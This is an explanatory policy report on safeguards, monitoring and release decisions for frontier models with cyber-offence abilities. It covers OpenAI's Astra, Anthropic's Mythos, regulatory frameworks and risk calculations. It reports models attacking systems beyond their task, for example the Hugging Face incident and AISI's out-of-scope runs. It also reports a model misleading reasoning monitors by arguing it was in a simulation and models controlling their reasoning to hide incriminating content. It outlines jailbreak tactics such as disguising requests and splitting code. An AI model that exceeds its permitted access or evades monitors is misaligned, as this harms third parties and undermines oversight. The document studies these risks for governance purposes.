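When Anthropic tested its monitors on three of the incidents, the new classifiers that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. The monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they, like the model, accepted its argument that it was in a simulation. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. A monitor that also checks actions and network traffic is harder to mislead, since a connection to a real company's server looks the same whatever the model writes about it.

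### The layers at release

When a model goes on sale, the developer can't choose its users' tasks or see their motives. NIST therefore recommends matching safeguards to the risk, gathering evidence that they work before anyone relies on them, and leaving a margin of safety for attacks discovered later. The EU Code requires safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure and gives refusals, filters and staged access as examples. The Shanghai framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release when a model is between its yellow and red lines.

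For cyber-offence, companies use several layers:

- **Refusals** come from training the model itself to turn down harmful requests.
- **Classifiers** check requests, answers or the model's internal activity, and can block an exchange that the model would have allowed.
- **Account monitoring** looks for patterns over many conversations, because a series of harmless-looking requests may add up to an attack.
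- **User vetting** checks who someone is and why they need advanced hacking help.
- **Staged access** gives trusted defenders a model, or its strongest abilities, before other people.

If the ransomware gang asks Astra for help moving through hospital networks, the model may refuse. If the gang disguises the request, a classifier may recognise the exploit code in the answer. If it splits the work into small pieces, account monitoring may connect them. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so the gang's early failures could make its later attempts harder. The gang could still open new accounts or use another company's model.

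OpenAI also runs a separate monitor whenever the released Astra uses tools, to stop an agent that attacks a company without being asked.

### Why attack and defence look alike

A request for help making nerve gas is rarely innocent, but security engineers routinely need help finding flaws in programs. In Appendix E.3, NIST gives examples of how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker can present a phishing message as a business email, or a search for flaws as a developer's attempt to fix them. They can also ask for separate pieces of code that are harmful only when combined.

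Whether a cyber request is legitimate or misuse often depends on facts unavailable to the model, such as whether the user owns the target server. NIST concludes that developers may be unable to block all such misuse without also blocking some legitimate work. Monitoring an account for longer provides more context, but a professional security tester's activity may look much like a criminal's.

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly false alarms build up. Suppose 100,000 accounts do security work and 100 of them belong to criminals. A monitor catches 95% of the criminals and wrongly flags only 2% of everyone else. It will flag 95 criminals and 1,998 legitimate users, so the share of flagged accounts that belong to criminals is:

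95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

Closing every flagged account would shut out about 21 honest users for each criminal. NIST suggests using cheap automated detection first and then having people check the results. This reduces mistakes, but it takes time and means people read more users' conversations.

NIST also suggests changing a model's output so that it is less useful to attackers, whatever the user's motive. For example, a visible mark on an AI-generated video of a real person makes the video less useful for fraud. This approach seems hard to apply to exploits, because a defender needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and an attacker can use the same code.

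### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

The clearest published measure of one of these layers is OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use wording or other tricks to try to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, a large improvement on Sol's 59%.

It is much less reassuring about an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

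1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

For Sol the figure would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal, and a jailbreak that works once may work many times and spread to other people. But OpenAI's monitoring may detect repeated attempts.

The score also depends on which jailbreaks OpenAI included. It can't show how Astra would respond to jailbreaks that nobody had yet invented, and it does not separate amateurs' methods from those of a well-funded team. NIST advises judging safeguards against the resources of the particular attackers they are meant to stop, which is not possible with a single average.

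The figure may be too pessimistic in some respects. It appears to measure the model's own refusals, so classifiers and account monitoring might stop some of the remaining 8.5%. A complete attack also usually requires more than one answer. A gang that needed help with ten separate steps would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly, unless one jailbreak worked for all of them.

Evidence from real use is less precise but covers attackers who adapt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 across seven areas of harm, including cyber operations. These cases show that monitoring catches some determined users. The number it misses is unknown, and a skilled group that avoided detection would not appear in the report.

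### The cost to defenders

OpenAI accepts that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. They may also interrupt long-running agents or tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops for customers who connect to the model through their own software. OpenAI said before the launch that it expected the safeguards to disrupt legitimate work more than it ultimately wants.

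A strict refusal policy can increase the danger from attackers who never use the developer's model. For example, if an engineer can't use the model to check a hospital's software, a flaw may go unfixed until a criminal finds it with another tool.

Staged access is meant to reduce this drawback. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted organisations. Members of the programme, Project Glasswing, include Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase (Fortune, 2026). In May OpenAI offered a specialised cyber version of ChatGPT only to defenders of critical infrastructure (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

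These programmes are meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. The models can clearly find such flaws. OpenAI was reporting Astra's two V8 zero-days to the software's maintainers in September, and it had earlier reported flaws that its models used in the Hugging Face incident. But users are protected only once they install the repair. NIST warns that organisations adopt defensive tools slowly, that many install updates late, and that a significant number of old systems can no longer receive them. The head start may also be short, since OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

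Another limit of trusted-access programmes is that they work best if the developer vets likely targets before they are attacked. Hugging Face's security team investigated the intrusion there using the company's own open-source models. OpenAI added the company to the trusted-access programme afterwards, which may help against later attacks but came too late for this one. A small hospital is also less likely than a large technology company to know that it should apply.

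Even so, restricting the strongest abilities to vetted users seems better than either refusing all advanced security work or offering it to everyone. The developer knows who these users are and has contracts with them, so it can allow requests it would have to refuse from a stranger. This helps most with tasks such as exploit development, where the wording of a request reveals little about its purpose.

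Vetting also has a weakness, because it checks the user and not the model. Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, as the testers did in July, and at the end of August the company was still preparing safety practices for them. A trusted partner who gave the model a very hard task and an open internet connection would recreate the conditions in which it attacked real systems.

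## Deciding whether to continue, release or stop

After a developer has tested a model and built its safeguards, someone has to decide whether to continue work on it. Most frameworks cover this decision in a few sentences and leave the judgement to the developer. GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule, which covers models rated Critical, so the company's handling of Astra is the best evidence so far of how such a rule works in practice.

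### What each framework requires

Under NIST's general framework, an organisation should stop developing and deploying a system that presents an unacceptable risk, such as a catastrophic one, until it can manage that risk. It should stop safely, since suddenly withdrawing a system can do harm if, for example, a hospital depends on it.

Manage 1.1 of the Berkeley profile turns this principle into go/no-go decisions. Before each major stage of development or deployment, a developer should compare the risks it has identified with the thresholds it set under Map 1.5. Stopping is easier before a large training run than before a release, when the company has already paid for the training and customers are waiting.

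The EU Code has the firmest rule. A signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must reduce them, for example by restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards, and then assess them again. The signatory judges acceptability using risk tiers it defined itself, but must justify the result to the AI Office.

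SB 53 requires a large developer to follow only the review process in its own framework, and contains no rule on when to stop. A developer with a permissive framework could therefore release a very dangerous model without breaking that part of the law.

Among the voluntary frameworks, Google DeepMind's allows a release if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Shanghai framework calls for suspending development or deployment when a model crosses a red line.

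| Document | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision | Who should hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's general framework | The organisation | Nobody outside it | Left to the organisation |
| Barrett and colleagues | The developer | Nobody outside it | The public, through system cards |
| EU Code | The signatory | The Commission, using its powers under the AI Act | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | The developer | Nobody beforehand, but the Attorney General can sue later | The public and the state |
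| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or a delegate | The board | The public, for major releases |

### Who decides inside the company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose other conditions. The chief executive or a designee then decides. According to OpenAI, the group cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive can also decide without it.

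The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, normally for a year at a time. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release first. The person responsible for the company's revenue therefore also makes the final decision before a release. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches, which gives them a small check on the process.

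Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divided the responsibility slightly differently, between the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Both arrangements put the people with the most information in charge and give no vote to anyone outside the company.

### What a developer must disclose

Under the EU Code, a signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim one. The report must explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable, which conditions would undermine that conclusion, and how it made the decision. Listing those conditions is especially useful for cyber-offence because the AI Office then knows what to watch for. A company might write, for example, that its conclusion depends on nobody finding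 a jailbreak that works on every kind of request.

The AI Office receives the report but doesn't have to approve it, so a release can go ahead before anyone there has read it. SB 53 is similar in that it requires a public summary at release but no licence.

Both regimes also require incident reports. The Code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

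The US federal government has a voluntary review process, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that its details are not public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had taken part in testing Astra and asked for no changes.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused certain training for two weeks |
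| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 18 August | Described new safeguards for development, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident and says it used the time to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. The pause covered certain reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI gives no exact dates, but the pause probably began before the company had its new test results for Astra, so it does not appear to have been a response to the model's hacking skill.

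On 7 August, OpenAI paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company as slowing Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required, although the framework itself uses the word "halt".

By 18 August the two-week pause was over. A significant number of Astra and other cyber-related workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first. It continued smaller-scale training to study how its models behaved and to check the safeguards. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had not used this monitoring on the models that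 attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what they could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The training run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so it was likely to produce a model at least as capable. OpenAI later disclosed that an internal model in training since then had already shown unprecedented performance on its benchmarks. The decision to resume training may therefore have mattered more than the decision to release Astra, although it received much less attention.

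### Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule

For a Critical model, version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But version 2 doesn't define that standard, and its appendix lists possible safeguards, and ways to check them, only for the High level. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

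OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard before the large run restarted. Its post of 7 August lists controls such as restricted network access and encrypted weights, and its post of 18 August describes stricter requirements for isolation, monitoring and alignment. Neither post presents these measures as the standard for a Critical model. OpenAI came closest in its post of 1 September, four days after the restart, which has a section headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities".

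That section sets one aim for misuse and another for unauthorised actions by the model, but does not specify the level of performance needed to meet either.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The rule requires OpenAI to specify a standard, which it could do internally, and the company says it restarted the run after introducing new safety and security requirements. It had also not yet rated Astra Critical when the run resumed. A complete halt might have been counterproductive, because the company needed to run Astra to test the safeguards and find out whether the model was Critical.

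The timing argument is the weakest part of this defence. OpenAI generally treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out, and it had been unable to rule it out since 7 August. The framework also calls for extreme caution with models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. If the halt applied only after a formal rating, a company could avoid it by delaying the rating.

The argument that the standard could be internal is stronger, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met an internal standard. OpenAI has never described a complete halt in Astra's development. On the public record, OpenAI seems to have served the rule's purpose for its riskiest work without following the rule's wording.

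*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already warned that the wording of even the High standard was very vague, and that it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

An earlier dispute was also about the framework's wording. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the framework required for a model with High cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the group's interpretation. The framework requires those safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", but it describes the danger they address as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. This could mean that High cyber capability alone triggers the requirement, or that the model must also have long-range autonomy.

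This kind of dispute can now have legal consequences under SB 53, which also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Because precise promises are easier to break, the law gives companies a reason to write vaguer rules.

### Whether the safeguards were good enough to release Astra

A developer could break the halt rule and still be right that its model was safe to release. OpenAI based its case for release on three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each one, it asked how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money an attacker needs.

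OpenAI then argued that refusals, monitoring and restricted access together made severe harm sufficiently unlikely. It also tested its older safeguards retrospectively and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face incident if it had applied them. At the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

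The evidence about the model's own conduct is less certain than these figures suggest. In simulated cyber tests before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled out access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Clear limits evidently help a lot, but 2 in 500 is a worrying rate for a model that many people will run many times a day. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour on a real network could be better.

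The institute also tested how well Astra could control its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. Astra followed an instruction restricting what it wrote in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol, though its control was much weaker over long stretches of reasoning. The institute did not test whether Astra could evade the monitors. Still, the result weakens one layer of OpenAI's case, because monitoring is supposed to catch the model when its training fails.

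OpenAI accepts some of this. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient may still be correct, but outsiders can't test it properly because OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report and has never put a number on "sufficiently minimize". Some of the missing details would help attackers, but OpenAI could publish the failure rate it considers acceptable without revealing how its monitors work.

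### What became of the rewrite

On 18 August Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI promised to combine its safeguards for training and release in the revised version, and to involve external organisations as its approach developed. It did not appear to have published the revised version by early December.

OpenAI's next models therefore fall under a halt rule, but the framework still does not define when a halt would end. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but a review doesn't have to lead to any change.

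A new version could also be weaker. When OpenAI published version 2, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Fortune (2025) reports that he was nonetheless glad overall to see the update. If the revision also materially changes OpenAI's SB 53 framework, the company must publish the new text and justify the change within 30 days. It has no such duty for a document that it keeps outside the law's scope.

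### Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to the trusted organisations in Project Glasswing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had no fixed cyber level comparable to Critical, so the decision looks more like a judgement about one model than the result of a rule.

OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted its most dangerous abilities, whereas Anthropic restricted access to its whole model. Anthropic's approach is safer against misuse, because a criminal with no access to a model can't try to jailbreak it. But it also denies the model to people who want it for medicine or ordinary programming, and to small organisations that need to defend themselves but are not on the access list. OpenAI's approach makes the model far more useful, but it depends on the refusals and monitors working.

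Astra also seems to be much better than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, yet OpenAI gave it the wider release. This is partly because the decisions were five months apart, and in that time safeguards improved and defenders had time to use strong models on their own software. Competition may be another reason, since a company gives up more by holding back a model when its rivals are about to offer something similar.

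A restricted release does little about dangers inside the company, such as theft of the weights or a test that reaches real systems.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models two months before it announced Mythos Preview. It argued that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stops loses its ability to do useful safety research. It also argued that a single company probably couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

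Version 3.0 of the policy kept a narrower commitment, under which Anthropic would delay a dangerous model while it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument, because a leading developer can slow down without letting a less careful one take the lead. But the commitment doesn't apply when competitors are close, which is when the pressure to compromise on safety is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead.

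A more general objection is that if every developer will pause only when the others do, none will pause first. A unilateral promise can break that deadlock by showing rivals and governments that a pause is possible. Staff can also hold their employer to it. But a promise that a company would abandon under pressure is worth little, and Anthropic was at least open about the change before it had to choose whether to pause.

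On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards the report described. Four days later OpenAI, traditionally seen as the less cautious of the two, confirmed that it was holding back its largest run. Axios described this as something of a role reversal.

OpenAI still released a leading model about two weeks later, which suggests that a company can pause briefly and partially without losing its position. This is little evidence about the effects of a pause of six months or a year, which a serious failure of safeguards might require. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without the pause, so a company may sometimes have a commercial reason to stop. He also said that the length and strength of such efforts would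 depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of setting a fixed delay. Her approach is sensible if someone can define that standard.

### When a rival has already released a similar model

Anthropic's reasoning about competitors resembles a clause that OpenAI added to its framework in 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

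- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The case for such a clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can switch to another model, yet they still burden honest users, including defenders. A company that adopts the clause is also more honest than one that keeps a rigid rule and quietly ignores it.

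Whether the argument works depends on what the attackers do after the stricter model stops them. Suppose 1,000 criminals want help with an attack, and only a rival's model is available. Its safeguards stop half of them, so 500 succeed. The table shows what happens when a second developer releases a similar model and the criminals try it first, then try the rival's if they fail. The figures are invented, and failing with one model doesn't change a criminal's chance of getting past the other's safeguards.

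| Outcome | Second developer stops 90% | Second developer stops 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed with the second developer's model | 100 | 400 |
| Fail there but succeed with the rival's | 450 | 300 |
| Total who succeed | 550 | 700 |

Lowering the second developer's safeguards from 90% to 60% lets another 150 criminals succeed, even though its model remains more protective than the rival's. Meeting OpenAI's third condition therefore doesn't guarantee meeting the first. If everyone who can get past the second developer's safeguards could also get past the rival's, the total is 500 both before and after the change, so the change does no harm. A developer would need evidence about real attackers to know which case it was in.

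The argument also fails for a model that attacks without being asked. One company's poorly contained model does not make another company's model less dangerous. If each model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2%. A competitor clause should therefore apply only to safeguards against misuse, but OpenAI's clause refers to safeguards in a capability area generally.

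The requirement to acknowledge a change publicly is the clause's best feature, because it lets others challenge the reasoning. However, OpenAI's framework also lets competitors' models influence a decision less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the framework doesn't separately require OpenAI to announce this publicly. Google DeepMind's comparison with other public models raises the same problem.

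OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the competitor clause for Astra. Mythos Preview and other strong models already existed, but OpenAI presented the release as meeting its normal requirement. Its published case does not show how much weight, if any, the group gave to those models.

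## Where the frameworks are silent or defer to one another

None of the standards and laws described so far sets an acceptable level of autonomous cyber-offence. Each leaves that level to another document or to the company itself. Suppose a company's new model can break into a moderately well-defended network, without help, in three attempts out of ten. The company could not determine from these documents whether that is too much for a public release.

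### Following the references

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard, to AI. Each organisation chooses, records and reviews its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies could follow the standard equally well even if one set its limit at a 10% success rate and the other at 90%.

NIST's general framework tells organisations to follow existing rules or sector guidelines on tolerable risk, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none. No sector guideline sets a limit for autonomous cyber-offence, so organisations have to set their own.

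The Berkeley profile, by Barrett and colleagues, builds on both documents and adds a good deal of detail, much of it drawn from developers' published practice and outside evaluation resources. This helps a company design a test, but guidance based on what companies already do can't show whether the whole industry is too permissive.

Barrett and colleagues also published three companion documents, one of which maps the profile to other standards and regulations. Its 2025 edition added the final EU AI Act and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Developers can use the mapping to avoid repeating work, for example by preparing one set of threat scenarios for several documents. They can't use it to find a set threshold, because the Seoul commitments also leave companies to define their own, with input from governments and others.

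In the third companion document, Barrett and colleagues tested their draft guidance on foundation models that developers had already released. Such a test can show whether the guidance makes sense for a real model, but it is weaker evidence about whether the guidance would have changed a release decision, since nobody had to delay a product because of the result.

The EU Code has more force, but a signatory still defines its own risk tiers and decides which are acceptable. The Code's main outside standard is the "state of the art", which for tests of autonomous hacking largely means the methods of the leading developers and the few organisations that test their models. The AI Office can reject a poor justification, but the Code sets no success rate for it to compare with the company's 30%.

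SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and describe how they use national and international standards. The best-known standards, from NIST and ISO, leave each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

According to GovAI, the EU and state laws also build partly on the companies' voluntary frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. Relying on these frameworks keeps the rules close to what developers can do, but if the leading companies relax their practices, the standard that regulators compare them with may loosen too.

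### How much the companies' frameworks commit them to

The answer therefore depends on what the companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, SaferAI, 2025) scores the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. Its 65 criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

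Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher first scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked all the scores. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The table's "combined best" column shows what a company would score if it adopted the strongest existing commitment on every criterion.

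| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | Combined best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The lowest overall score was 8%, for the Canadian company Cohere.

Risk analysis is the group that bears most directly on how much risk is too much, and its highest score is lower than any other group's. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, puts figures on severe harm but doesn't state what chance of that harm it would accept. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Outsiders therefore have no published standard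 to compare with Astra's 91.5% refusal rate.

The median score for measures against loss of control was also very low, at 6%. Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. The EU Code partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to look beyond the four listed risks, whatever their own frameworks contain.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gaps have different causes. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so an AI company that lacks them could copy them. But good methods for setting a tolerance for AI risk may not exist yet. That seems to be the case for cyber-offence, since published estimates of its harm differ widely.

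The scores measure written commitments, not how well a company manages risk. A company could score well with a precise threshold that is far too high, or score badly because it keeps good procedures private. The choice of evidence can also change the ranking. Meta scored 21% to Google DeepMind's 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

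SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The team discloses this and published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether its scoring was too generous. Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of its policy, written before the company dropped its promise to pause.

### The case for flexible rules

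Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their findings, which is that low scores may be natural in a young field and that a company that makes a firm promise too early may promise the wrong thing. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's concern that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom similarly argues that legislators can't write perfect rules for AI and leave them unchanged, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He would rather have independent verifiers compete with one another and be accountable for real-world results.

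The speed with which models outgrew Cybench supports part of this argument.

But flexibility also lets a company remove a rule that a model is about to break or has already broken. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. Google DeepMind's second framework had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks. The third replaced them with a single, more general threshold.

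These changes may have had good technical reasons, but outsiders can't tell without an explanation. Anthropic explained at length why it removed its promise to pause, so critics could at least dispute its reasons. Requiring every company to publish its changes and the reasons for them would add little work, and companies could still revise their tests.

The immaturity of the science is also a better reason to keep tests flexible than to keep risk tolerances flexible. A new benchmark may show that an old one was too easy, but it can't determine how many deaths or how much damage the public should have to risk. A framework could therefore fix a tolerance for several years and still let developers change how they test for it. Connecting test results to the tolerance is difficult, however, because it requires estimates of harm that are still unreliable.

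### Openly released weights

The company frameworks work best when the developer controls access to its model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses that control, because nobody can recall the copies.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones at hacking by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra by about March or April 2027. Restricting Astra's advanced abilities would then have given defenders roughly half a year, which is long enough to repair many flaws in browsers and operating systems but probably not in seldom-updated hospital equipment.

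Many companies that could produce such a model have not published a framework. When Stelling and colleagues did their assessment, six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published a framework nor signed the commitments.

Barrett and colleagues come closest to filling this gap by recommending structured access or staged release. A developer that offers a model through its own service for a few months can see how people misuse it before making a decision it can't reverse. The EU Code has more legal weight and also covers open models with systemic risk. The Commission can order a recall, but that would do little about copies already on criminals' computers.

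Open weights also weaken any threshold that compares a model with what is already available. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Once one open model enables an attack, no later model can uniquely enable it, however much easier it makes the attack. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a 2021 baseline, but its competitor clause could bring the problem back.

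### Many agents working together

Most thresholds describe what one model can do, but an attacker can run many copies of it. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents in its browser research, and agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face over several days.

Suppose one agent has a 2% chance of finding a usable flaw in a day. If 64 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

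1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 73%

Copies of the same model tend to try the same ideas, so the true figure would probably be lower. But agents that share their findings and divide up the work could do better than the formula predicts. A single-agent test can't show which effect is stronger.

The EU Code comes closest to covering the risks of AI systems used together. Its list of worrying tendencies includes collusion with other AI systems, and it requires testers to match the effort of likely attackers, which could mean running as many agents as those attackers could afford. But the Code has developers assess each model separately. A gang might use one company's model to plan an attack and another's to write the exploits, without either model reaching its developer's threshold. Neither company has a duty to test the combination, and each may be unable to get a version of the other's model without safeguards.

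### Improvements after release

Users can make a released model more capable by connecting it to better tools, writing better software around it or training it further. The developer will then have tested a weaker system than the one attackers have.

Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on allowing for improvements in a model's capabilities from fine-tuning and new tools. Microsoft and Anthropic scored highest, with 50% each. Microsoft promises to retest its models at least every six months to check for these improvements. The EU Code's six-monthly updates for a signatory's most capable models serve a similar purpose, and regulators can enforce them.

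Six months is a long interval between tests for cyber-offence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the Zero Energy network, but two models released in the following months succeeded. An existing model can also improve suddenly when its tools change, as GPT-5.5 did on ExploitBench. A developer could shorten the interval by repeating its tests whenever someone publishes an important new tool, although it would have to decide which tools were important.

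The developer of a closed model can respond to a worrying result by tightening the model's safeguards, while the developer of an open model can warn people and perhaps delay the next release.

### Risk added up across developers

Each framework asks whether one developer's risk is acceptable. The public faces the risk from all of them together.

None of the frameworks includes a way to divide a shared limit on risk among developers, and no government has set such a limit. Suppose a government would tolerate a 1% chance a year that AI causes a catastrophic cyber-attack, and ten developers each build a model that could cause one. If the chances are independent and equal, each developer has to stay at or below about 0.1% a year. If each instead treats 1% as its own limit, the combined chance could reach about 9.6%.

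Most companies also don't closely track changes in risk outside their own models, such as attackers' growing skill. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this measure. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%.

The EU arrangement comes closest to filling this gap, since the AI Office receives reports on every signatory's most capable models and could compare them. The Code doesn't require the Office to add up the risks, which would be difficult because companies use different tiers and rating scales. Common thresholds, such as those Anterola and colleagues propose, would make this easier.

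### Whether defenders can keep up

How dangerous a model is also depends on how quickly people can repair the flaws it finds. NIST's draft on misuse comes closest to dealing with this, because developers following it consider which defences a model would face. But it doesn't give them a way to measure defenders' capacity or make a release depend on that capacity.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a new model to defenders six months before attackers have anything as good. The model finds 40 serious flaws a week in widely used software, but the maintainers can repair only 25. After 26 weeks, they have repaired 650 flaws and 390 are still open. Finding flaws faster would only lengthen the list. The maintainers need help writing and testing repairs, and their users need to install the repairs.

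Companies have started to provide some of this help through their trusted-access programmes. A stronger rule would make wider release depend on evidence that the most important repairs had reached users. But one slow maintainer could then delay a product used by millions, so the rule would need a time limit or an exception.

### Why cybersecurity standards do not fill these gaps

NIST is adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, one of the best-known existing standards for defending computers, to AI. The framework covers an organisation's work from preventing attacks to recovering from them. The draft Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), released in December 2025, has three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

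This guidance is for organisations protecting themselves. A hospital could use it to prepare for faster attackers, or to stop someone tampering with an AI tool its staff rely on. An AI developer could use it to protect its models' weights. But securing a model doesn't make its abilities less dangerous, so a developer with excellent security could still release a model that is very good at attacking other people.

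The profile most directly affects defenders' capacity, though only to a limited extent. It can help the hospital improve its defences, but the developer doesn't learn how many hospitals have done so, and the hospital has no say in when the developer releases its next model.

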